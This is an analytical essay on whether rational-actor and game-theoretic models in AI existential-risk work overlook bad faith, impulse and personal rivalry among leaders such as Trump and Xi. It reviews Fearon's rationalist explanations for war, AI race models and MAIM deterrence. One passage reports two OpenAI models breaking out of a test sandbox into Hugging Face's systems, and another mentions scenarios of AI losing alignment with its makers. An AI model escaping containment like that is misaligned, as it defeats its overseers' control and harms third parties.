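# Do Rational-Actor Models Miss Bad Faith, Impulsiveness and Personal Rivalry in Government?

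## The critique and the background it needs

People who study the dangers of advanced AI have to predict what governments and companies will do about them. They ask whether the United States would slow down if China did, whether China would honor a treaty, or whether a company such as OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model while its competitors kept going. Their answers depend a good deal on who they imagine making the decision, such as a state that reasons like one careful person or a particular president at a particular moment.

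Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The technology at issue is usually superintelligence, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define as AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of mental work. President Donald Trump uses the word more loosely, as a general name he prefers to "artificial intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Analysts also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that is about as capable as people in all areas.

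An actor model is a set of assumptions about what a decision-maker wants, believes and can do, which an analyst uses to explain or predict decisions. In the minimal sense of the term, a rational actor has consistent goals and picks the option that best serves them, given what it believes. Analysts of AI often also assume that the actor's goals are survival, security, wealth or power, and that it judges correctly what serves them. This stronger assumption can be called well-understood self-interest.

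Rational-actor models usually also assume a unitary actor, meaning a state or company that the analyst treats as one person with one set of goals. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a series of interactions between two main players, the United States and China. A two-player model like this cannot represent a disagreement within either government. Yet in June 2026, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, two members of Trump's cabinet differed over what to do with any government stake in AI companies. The Treasury secretary favored using the equity to seed savings accounts for Americans, while the Commerce secretary favored a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Omitting such differences doesn't matter for some questions, but it makes the model unsuitable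 for others.

The same few people recur in the decisions of 2025 and 2026. Trump has been president since January 2025, and Xi Jinping leads China. Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon as Secretary of Defense, which the administration calls Secretary of War. Scott Bessent is Treasury secretary and Howard Lutnick is Commerce secretary. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until he stepped down in 2026 to co-chair the president's science council, as KUNR reported. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, Sam Altman heads OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI and runs SpaceX, also led a government efficiency drive for Trump in early 2025. Jensen Huang was chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen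 Huang's resignation*.

### The argument

Critics of rational-actor analysis seldom set their case out in full. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Existential-risk analysis predicts what powerful actors will do from their well-understood self-interest.
2. Real officials often act in bad faith, on impulse or out of personal rivalry.
3. These departures are large enough to change outcomes.
4. The analysis therefore misjudges both the risks and the remedies.

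The three kinds of conduct in the second premise challenge the rational-actor assumption in different ways. Bad faith means giving reasons one does not hold, or making promises one does not intend to keep. A liar can be entirely rational, so bad faith is a problem only for analysts who take officials at their word. Impulsiveness means deciding with little deliberation and giving little weight to later consequences. It conflicts more directly with the assumption that someone weighed the options. Personal rivalry is enmity or competition for status between particular people that affects their decisions. It need not involve faulty reasoning. An official may calculate very well how to humiliate an enemy, but an analyst who assumed that the official wanted security or wealth will still make the wrong prediction.

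### An exchange about equilibrium

A reader's comment on *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post by the AI Futures Project, makes the critique briefly and clearly. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in story form of how AI might overtake its makers. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy idea by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and seeing where the story breaks down.

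One of their examples is legal liability for AI developers. In the *AI 2027* story, a leading American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may not share its makers' aims, while a Chinese competitor trails by two months. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and give up its lead. A liability law passed the year before does little to settle that choice. The group also used the test to find a gap in its own draft of a later scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, but noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so they added a crash program to build it.

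The objection is to what the group says about incentives. The group writes that plans often go wrong because planners assume, for no apparent reason, that some actor will not follow its incentives; a country that signs a safety agreement, for instance, is probably looking for a way out of it. The group wants planners to ask whether the world in the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If *u* measures how well an outcome serves actor *i*, *a* is what *i* does and *A* is what everyone else does, then *u*(*a*, *A*) ≥ *u*(*b*, *A*) for every other action *b* open to *i*, and the same holds for each of the other actors. The formula does not restrict which interests count toward *u*, so they could include revenge as well as national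 security.

According to a footnote in the post, actors may fail to serve their own interests because they coordinate poorly, lack knowledge or don't consider every possibility, and scenario writers should make such reasons explicit. All three are failures of knowledge or organization. The post does address motives elsewhere. One question it suggests is what happens if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

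The reader thought the equilibrium test useless for a president like Trump. Tariffs, incoherent export controls and other moves looked to the reader like products of "ego or whim" that served neither a nation nor even a large interest group. The comment concludes that rational-actor theory should be applied to a nation only if that nation has stably followed the theory's predictions. The reader also imagined Xi going on national television and mocking Trump as a coward about AGI. The two countries' incentives would barely change, so the theory predicts no change in policy, but the reader was certain that American policy would shift massively.

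The rule is better than the thought experiment. It makes the use of a model depend on the model's record, which anyone can check, and it would let an analyst treat one government as a rational actor but not another. The reader is certain about the insult but cites no case, and admits that such a brazen provocation is unlikely.

In a reply in the thread, someone who was apparently a writer for the AI Futures Project blog partly accepted the critique. The writer did not claim that the world is in equilibrium, but defended the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves significantly against its incentives, that counts against the plan, though not decisively. A planner might reasonably argue that the president will probably behave irrationally in the way the plan requires.

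That answers half of the objection. It covers plans that need somebody to act against their incentives, but the reader also worries about plans that work only if everybody follows their incentives. Deterrence, for example, depends on a leader who considers the damage from retaliation before acting, and it would pass the equilibrium check. A planner could still find the weakness with the post's own "what if" questions if they asked about a leader's temper and vanity as well as about secret ambition.

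### "Rational actorism"

The complaint about rational-actor models is older than AI. Until Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, officials in Washington expected Saddam Hussein to hold back, and scholars of foreign policy have cited such failures against the rational-actor model ever since. The fullest recent version aimed at AI is the journalist Robert Wright's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, published in NonZero in July 2026. Wright calls the fault "rational actorism", a naive faith in human rationality.

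Wright starts from an incident that month in which two OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Wright then imagines a private group using a similar AI agent to take down part of the American power grid. Hawks in Washington blame China on circumstantial evidence, an unwise president retaliates against Chinese grids, China responds, and the conflict escalates to missile strikes. Wright does not think this is likely within a year or two, but thinks it is likely enough to justify a serious effort to prevent it.

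Two people answered an earlier version of the scenario. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* thought a false accusation against China was unlikely and added that the evidence suggests states usually limit their retaliation for cyberattacks. Someone well known in AI policy, whom Wright does not name, said that officials would not jump to a conclusion if the grid went down and the culprit was uncertain. Wright thinks both assumed, without saying so, that the president appoints capable, truthful people to the intelligence agencies and listens to them. Wright counters with a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a senior administration official described Trump as being in "revenge mode" during eleven days of bombing Iran.

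Wright jokes about the size of the sample, and two replies are weak evidence for a theory about a whole profession. Joshi's answer is also a poor example of naive faith, because it appeals to how states have behaved after past cyberattacks, which is the kind of record that the reader of the AI Futures post demanded. It is fair to ask whether that record is still a good guide under a president with different advisers, and this is a more precise question than whether people are rational.

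Wright also argues that observers see the domestic pressures on their own leaders but overlook those on foreign ones, a point that does not depend on Trump. Americans may think Xi is free to pursue China's interests coolly, when he may sometimes have to indulge popular nationalism. An American president who counted on Xi to stay cool-headed in a crisis could then take risks that a better-informed one would avoid.

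### What would support or refute each premise

Texts on existential risk differ on whether they predict behaviour from self-interest, but some state the assumption outright. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models states as rational actors that put survival and security first, but only for the sake of argument, to show that the case for racing to superintelligence fails on its own terms. Hendrycks and Khoja defend a deterrence scheme that depends on the prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) proposes in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

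Other work does not fit the description. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which draws on the political scientist James Fearon, lists irrational decision-making among the reasons states fight. In the online discussion *AGI probably not 2027*, an *AI 2027* author said that the scenario shows lobbyists and chief executives overpowering a "bumbling" government. The reader who had complained of flattery partly agreed but still found the executive branch implausibly farsighted, and added that anger over American tariffs might be clouding that judgment.

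Some critics make the opposite complaint. Max Winga, commenting on a post about the geopolitics of superintelligence, objected that far too much writing on the subject assumes states that are "uninformed, irrational, & neutered". *AI researchers don't understand the state* criticizes people in the field for imagining a game among AI companies in which governments are only part of the background. The first premise therefore looks sound for a group of formal and strategic papers but doubtful for the field as a whole.

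Evidence about officials' motives is harder to get. Private messages, sworn testimony or a court's findings can show that an official did not believe a stated reason. Uneven treatment can also show this, as when an official punishes one company and spares another in the same position. A stated reason is more credible if the official gave it before the quarrel and applied it to everyone.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the digital-rights group EFF and its allies argued in a court brief that the department acted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. But the department could point to a general policy that conflicted with the company's terms. Anthropic's July 2025 contract ruled out certain uses of its models, and a January 2026 memo from Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints", as Techdirt's *Trump’s Two-Faced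 AI Policy* recounts. The memo doesn't explain why officials later went as far as they did, and the EFF brief's account of their motives is one side's unproven inference.

A policy reversal alone is also weak evidence of impulse. In June 2025 Lutnick's department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Within a year the renamed body was preparing to review models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, a change that Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* likened to mild panic. But officials had received new information in the meantime. Bessent had called in the heads of banks to discuss the risks of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes later reversals to competing concerns, including fear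 of Chinese access and uncertainty about what the technology can do. To show that a reversal was impulsive, one would want to know how long officials deliberated, whom they consulted, and whether anything relevant had changed.

Even a well-documented outburst may have little effect, because courts, agencies or markets may push policy back to roughly what interests alone would predict. The best evidence that departures from interest change outcomes would be a set of lasting decisions that forecasters working from interests got wrong and forecasters who studied the particular leader got right. If the two groups did equally well, the critique would lose most of its force for ordinary policy. It would still have some force for rare crises, because a model that predicts nearly every decision correctly is a poor guide if it misses one that starts a war.

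The premises do not establish that the analysis misjudges the remedies, because its errors can run in either direction. An impulsive president might wreck an agreement that served the country, or sign one that every adviser had thought impossible. Critics have to show that some recommendation changes once the analyst allows for bad faith, impulse or enmity. For comparison, the critics of deterrence quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither side could tell when its rival's research had become dangerous. That objection concerns what leaders know and holds even if every leader is prudent, so a critic of rational-actor models must identify some additional danger that comes from leaders' motives or haste. If a recommendation holds whether or not leaders are rational, as the AI Futures Project hopes of policies that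 work across many plausible futures, the dispute over rationality makes no difference to it.

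## What counts as a rational actor

Observers would probably call a president irrational for lying to an ally, cancelling an agreement in a fit of temper, or harming the country to ruin a personal enemy. But calling an actor rational can mean at least three things: that its preferences are consistent, that its goals are self-interested, or that its beliefs are accurate. Social scientists call rationality "thin" when they mean only consistency, and "thick" when they add self-interest, accuracy or both. Many analysts of AI assume that actors follow their well-understood self-interest, which is a thick standard. Most of the conduct that worries the critics conflicts with only part of that standard.

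### Consistency, self-interest and accuracy

Consistent preferences are, among other things, transitive: an actor that prefers a treaty to sanctions, and sanctions to war, also prefers the treaty to war. An analyst can represent such preferences with numbers, called utilities, which are higher for outcomes the actor likes better. Since actors seldom know for certain what a choice will lead to, the standard model has them weight each outcome's utility by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

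EU(*a*) = *p*(*o*₁ | *a*) × *u*(*o*₁) + *p*(*o*₂ | *a*) × *u*(*o*₂) + …

Here each *o* is a possible outcome, *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the actor gives to that outcome if it does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The actor picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an official thinks a threat has a 60% chance of winning a concession, worth 10, and a 40% chance of starting a quarrel, worth −5. The threat's expected utility is 6 − 2 = 4, so the official makes it if the only alternative is doing nothing, worth 0.

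The formula does not specify what the official values, or whether 60% is a sensible estimate. Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* that rationalist models can include altruism, although the standard ones assume self-interested actors. Some models assume that every player has a correct picture of the world. Others allow uncertainty, provided that players revise their beliefs properly as evidence comes in and make no systematic errors. A rational actor in these models can still be badly informed or unlucky.

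Bad faith need not violate any of the three assumptions, since a liar can be consistent, selfish and well informed. Spite violates only the assumption of self-interest. Enmity can also distort beliefs. In research that Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe, people strongly attached to their own nation saw malign intentions in countries they disliked and benign ones in countries they liked, even when both were shown behaving identically. If personal enmity has a similar effect, an official feuding with a company's chief executive may misjudge the company as well as wish it harm.

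Impulsiveness is harder to classify. A leader who always cares little about next year is short-sighted but may be consistent. A leader is inconsistent if their ranking of two options flips as the date approaches, without any new information. A leader who acts without considering the likely results has a different problem, since the probabilities behind the decision do not reflect the available evidence.

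### What spite costs

A spiteful actor can still follow the expected-utility formula. Suppose an actor values an outcome at *x* − *s* × *y*, where *x* is its own gain, *y* is a rival's gain, and *s* measures how much it minds the rival's success. The actor is selfish if *s* is 0 and altruistic if *s* is negative. A proposed deal gives the actor 10 and the rival 12. If talks break down, the actor gets 4 and the rival 1.

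The deal is worth 10 − 12*s* to the actor, and the breakdown is worth 4 − *s*. The actor refuses the deal when 4 − *s* > 10 − 12*s*, or when *s* is greater than 6/11 (about 0.55). Above that threshold, the actor is willing to lose 6 to make the rival lose 11.

An analyst who assumed self-interest would predict that the actor would accept the deal at every value of *s*, and would try to save a failing deal by offering the actor more. With *s* at 0.6, reducing the rival's gain from 12 to a little under 11 would also work, even though no one would receive more.

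A refusal does not prove spite, though. A government may dislike a rival's gain out of long-term self-interest, because the rival could later turn it into weapons. The two motives can be distinguished when the rival's gain poses no threat, or when the actor keeps accepting losses to hurt someone who can no longer harm it.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics of rational-actor models have a fair complaint when analysts choose an actor's motive after seeing what the actor did. If a president signs a deal, the analyst can say he wanted the money, and if he rejects it, that he wanted revenge. Used this way, the theory fits any event, so it can't predict which one will happen.

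The analyst can avoid this by estimating the taste beforehand from other decisions. Suppose the actor in the example once gave up 3 to cost its rival 5, but declined to give up 4 for the same result. Its *s* then lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The model now makes two testable predictions, that the actor will refuse the deal that gives the rival 12 and that it will accept an otherwise identical deal that gives the rival 8.

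Researchers have done something like this with other preferences. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report experiments in which more patient decision-makers were more likely to favor complex treaties with many member countries, which bring long-term benefits. In a survey of German members of parliament, those who identified with the world as a whole gave less weight to material costs and benefits when deciding whether to comply with international law. Such results show that a trait measured in one setting can predict choices in another. But the choices were hypothetical, and a president is unlikely to take part in such a study. For a sitting leader, an analyst has to estimate the taste from past conduct and assume that it is stable.

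### How rational actors end up at war

Even selfish actors with consistent goals can produce results that are bad for all of them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) notes that wars cause losses and asks why rational leaders do not avoid them by agreeing in advance to the settlement the war would produce.

Two states, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs A *c*A and B *c*B. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. Both prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to fighting, and because the costs are positive, this bargaining range always exists. In Fearon's illustration, two players are dividing $100 but can each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each player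 more than $30 leaves both better off.

The result requires that the players can divide the stake finely and do not enjoy gambling on all or nothing. Fearon also sets aside states that like fighting for its own sake. Spite weakens that last condition. If one of the two players has an *s* of 0.6, fighting is worth 30 − 0.6 × 30 = 12 to that player, who will accept no less than $45 of the $100. The other player would still give up as much as $70 to avoid a fight, so a deal remains possible. If both have an *s* of 0.6, the range shrinks to between $45 and $55, and if both have an *s* above 1, it disappears. One-sided spite thus increases the share the other player must give up, but it does not rule out a deal as long as the parties can adjust the shares freely. The spiteful player benefits because their minimum rises from $30 to $45, so a selfish player would do well to fake spite.

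Faking of this kind falls under Fearon's first explanation for war, private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it. If each player in the $100 game is certain of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Rational players with the same information should not disagree like this, so at least one must know something the other does not. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or resolve, and sometimes by hiding it. Talk alone therefore does little to resolve the disagreement. If A demanded less whenever B said it would fight, B would always say so, and A would learn nothing.

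In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to bluster and discounted the warning. To be believed, a state may have to do something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilize its army, and this can itself cause the war. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians supposed, but Russia had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they meant to win would have made winning less likely.

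Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has a secret. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. States face a similar problem when one is gaining strength, because the rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate later.

Suppose A and B now divide a stake worth 1 in every period, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from *p*₁ today to *p*₂ from the next period on. If B values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it attacks at once when

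*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − *δ*)²

With chances of 0.3 and 0.7, a *δ* of 0.9 and a war that costs B 2, the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.02. B expects 5 in total from attacking now. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1.9, even if A hands over everything in the first period, because A will use its new strength to demand nine-tenths of the stake in every later period. In this model, B fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not an attack. Finland made a comparable judgment in 1939 when it refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there.

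Fearon's last explanation is that some stakes may be indivisible, as when two princes claim one throne, so no compromise falls within the bargaining range. He finds this less convincing, since the parties can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a lottery would settle who gets the throne if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

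Bad faith is therefore a weak objection to rationalist models, because deception and broken promises are how Fearon's rational states come to fight. Fearon does acknowledge limits to the model. It treats each state as a single person and leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others bear the burden, a mechanism Fearon considers very important in practice. Fearon also does not deny that irrationality causes wars. Rational leaders whose opponent stands firm should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than expected, yet Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis had lowered their estimate of their chances of winning for that reason. The conditions that lead Fearon's states to fight are also too common to predict any particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute ended in war is much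 like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Rationality as a way of deciding

Some scholars judge rationality by how a government reached its decision. In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) argue that a rational decision rests on a credible theory of how the world works and comes out of a deliberative process. A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic holds together and the evidence supports it. Deliberation requires robust and uninhibited debate, although a leader may settle the matter if the debate does not. Gluck (2023) explains in *What Makes a State Rational?* that Mearsheimer and Rosato also require leaders to put the survival of the state first, but say little about goals because they think most states meet that test.

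This definition classifies the three kinds of conduct differently than expected utility does. A snap decision by one leader is irrational under it, even if it happens to serve the leader's goals. Lying to a foreign government can be rational, but lying to colleagues cannot, because deceit within the government corrupts the debate. An official who misleads the cabinet may therefore be a rational individual in a state that is behaving irrationally.

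Mearsheimer and Rosato examined ten decisions that others often call irrational, including Germany's choice in July 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and judged all ten rational. They judged four other decisions irrational, among them the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In their view, the invasion relied on discredited theories about spreading democracy by force, and senior officials shut down discussion of what would follow the fall of Baghdad. They conclude that most states are rational most of the time, but that this does not guarantee peace.

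The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo disputes this definition in *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with Mearsheimer and Rosato in *Foreign Affairs*. Yarhi-Milo's main objection is that the definition cannot be falsified, because an observer can rarely tell real deliberation from a performance of it. Days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of the Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Mearsheimer and Rosato nonetheless count the invasion as rational and the Iraq war as irrational, although American officials argued over Iraq. They reply that Putin dismissed no minister or top general in the run-up to the war, and that hostility to Ukraine's joining NATO was widespread in the Russian elite. Neither point shows that anybody debated the invasion freely, since officials could agree in opposing NATO membership without having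 deliberated over whether to invade.

Gluck finds the same gap in other cases. For instance, the book reports that President Lyndon Johnson met advisers before escalating in Vietnam but gives almost no detail of what they discussed. Gluck also doubts that reasoning from a credible theory differs much from estimating each option's likely results, which is expected utility again. Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality* notes that the book's list of noncredible theories includes audience costs, the theory that leaders make threats believable by exposing themselves to punishment at home if they back down. Fearon lists such exposure among the ways to send a costly signal, so a leader who took that advice would risk counting as irrational by the book's test.

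Kertzer (2024), in *How Political Psychologists Think*, complains that the book it discusses mistakes revisions of particular modeling assumptions for rejections of rationality in general. The same complaint applies to critics of rational-actor models. For example, finding that a leader takes unusual risks to avoid a loss changes the utilities in a model, but it does not show that the leader has stopped choosing among options.

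### Evidence about the people who decide

Whether real officials meet any of these standards is an empirical question, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues treat rationality as a matter of degree. In the research they review, highly experienced elites are better at strategic bargaining than other people and more likely to decide as the rational model predicts, but they are also more prone to overconfidence. One study finds that people act most like the rational model when they are both self-interested and motivated to think strategically, and that many people lack one trait or the other.

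Similar information does not guarantee similar judgments either. Hafner-Burton and colleagues observe that the Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq but very different beliefs about it. Yarhi-Milo and two colleagues surveyed 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament and found that their judgments of a foreign signal's credibility depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

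Much of the other evidence comes from students or people recruited online. Mearsheimer and Rosato object that people answering questions for a small reward will be more careless than leaders making life-and-death choices. Hafner-Burton and colleagues partly agree. They argue that a theory about all human beings can be tested on students, but that the results may not apply to elites where they differ from other people, and their own review suggests that they do differ. Some well-known findings in the field have also failed to replicate.

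The same difficulty affects the dispute about deliberation. Yarhi-Milo cites experiments in which groups of online respondents made foreign-policy choices and were no less biased than individuals. That undermines the idea that discussion alone cancels out bias. But a government also has specialist staff, set procedures for gathering information, and departments with reasons to expose each other's mistakes. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that these can make a policy more rational than any of the officials who worked on it, provided that the institutions reward serious argument. Departments whose heads are afraid to contradict the president would not meet that condition.

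## How existential-risk analysis uses rational actors

Formal models of the AI race assign numbers to the outcomes each state or company cares about, and predict what it will do if its rivals calculate the same way. They leave out specialist staff, cabinet arguments and department heads who fear the president. The critics' first premise is true of these models, but the critics overlook a separate literature on malevolent and fanatical leaders and underrate how much hostility the models already contain.

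### A race with enmity built in

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

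The teams maximize expected utility, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and taking a win from a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

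safety = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
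| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Enmity can therefore matter a lot in a model whose players are perfectly rational. A feud between two chief executives would be represented by a higher *e*. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *e* can also be high without hatred, for example if a company expects the winner to put it out of business.

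The paper leaves enmity (*e*) above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival win, "beyond the scope", but its formula for ignorant teams still works there. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 2, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises to 75%. Each team's expected utility is then 0.25 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × −1) = 0, the same as in a certain disaster. With any more enmity, both teams would prefer certain disaster to the race. The model gives them no way to act on that preference, for instance by wrecking each other's safeguards, so it probably understates the danger from teams this spiteful.

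Every team also has the same fixed level of enmity, *e*. A more elaborate version could vary it, but somebody would still have to supply the values. If Xi insulted Trump on television, as the reader of the AI Futures Project's post imagined, an analyst could raise *e* and calculate how far safety would fall, but the size of the increase would have to come from outside the model.

### Trust between rational states

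*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states are rational, put survival first and understand what superintelligence would do for whoever builds it. Advocates of racing tend to reason as if the race were a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that in such a dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

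*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race is a trust dilemma instead, because racing brings a danger of war, of losing control of the AI and of concentrating power at home. In its illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both build superintelligence get 1 each. A state that builds while the other holds back gets 2, and the other gets 0. Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back, and building is the best response to one that builds. If the rival builds with probability *q*, holding back is better while

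10(1 − *q*) > 2(1 − *q*) + 1*q*

or while *q* is below 8/9. With these payoffs, a state could think that its rival would probably cheat and still do better by holding back. The numbers are only illustrative, but they explain why the paper thinks that verification could be far from perfect.

According to the paper, two states that could show each other they were reliably rational would also have enough reason to trust each other and would need little enforcement. A reader who doubts either leader's judgment should not accept this claim, even if the paper's payoffs are right. The states would then need inspections and penalties in place of mutual confidence.

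A rational state is also not necessarily a safe one. In another of the paper's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a loss of control that threatens humanity. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers being at China's mercy just as bad as extinction. A state with those beliefs would build superintelligence, risking everyone's survival, even if its leader were not impulsive, spiteful or misinformed.

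### Deterrence by sabotage

Other analysts expect states to stop each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The main players, the United States and China, each choose whether to make such a bid and whether to attack the other's project.

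The outcomes have no numerical payoffs, but their ranking is clear. A rival could dominate everyone else if its AI project succeeds, or destroy everyone else if it loses control of the AI, so a state that cares about survival will take serious risks to stop the project. Since each side knows this, neither should start one. Attacks would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centers would not solve the problem for a state that wanted to race, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

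Deterrence of this kind has at least three requirements: a state must be able to see what its rival is building, its threat of sabotage must be credible, and the sabotage must do enough damage to outweigh the possible gain. As a rough illustration, suppose a successful bid is worth 10, a sabotaged one is worth −5, and holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops the bid, the bid's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, so the threat deters only when *p* is above 2/3. To stop the bid, the rival must notice it, decide to attack and attack effectively. If each step has a 90% chance given the one before, *p* is 73% and the threat deters the bid, but at 85% each, *p* is only 61% and it does not. The decision also depends on the bidder's own estimate of *p*, so a leader who thinks the other side is bluffing will go ahead even if the true chance of sabotage is 90%.

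Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect good faith from anyone. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and so would continue its own work. But they write that MAIM "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors", and they propose strict controls on AI chips to keep those capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. This divides the world into rogues, which must be denied the technology, and great powers, which can be deterred. It leaves out a great power whose leader is impulsive or vengeful. Chip controls cannot keep the technology from such a leader, and deterrence may not work on them either.

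### What MAIM asks of leaders

Much of the criticism of MAIM would hold even if every leader were prudent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state might mistake a rival's chip purchases for a bid for dominance when the rival was only planning a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Officials in two American administrations said they were surprised by the capable, cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A state would also have good reason to spread false information about its progress to avoid sabotage, which would make the problem worse.

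Other objections concern judgment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that leaders would need to be very confident that a rival's AI threatened them before attacking it, and might not be. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a data center is unthinkable to most people. If China threatened to attack, the United States might think it was bluffing. Even if both countries understood the situation, an American president might refuse a sensible settlement because it looked like giving in to blackmail. Antiwar feeling could also push a president into a settlement that the country should refuse.

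*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The last is that the party to be deterred takes costs and benefits into account, though it need not be perfectly rational. Domestic pressure, a leader's psychology or a sense of approaching crisis could lead to decisions that look reckless from outside. MIRI also sees a reason for optimism here, since a cautious leader might decline a gamble that was worth taking on average. But its main objections are that nobody could monitor the proposed red lines reliably and that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

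In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make leaders careless about losing control of their own AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States is behaving as race models predict. China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which is inconsistent with being in a race. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

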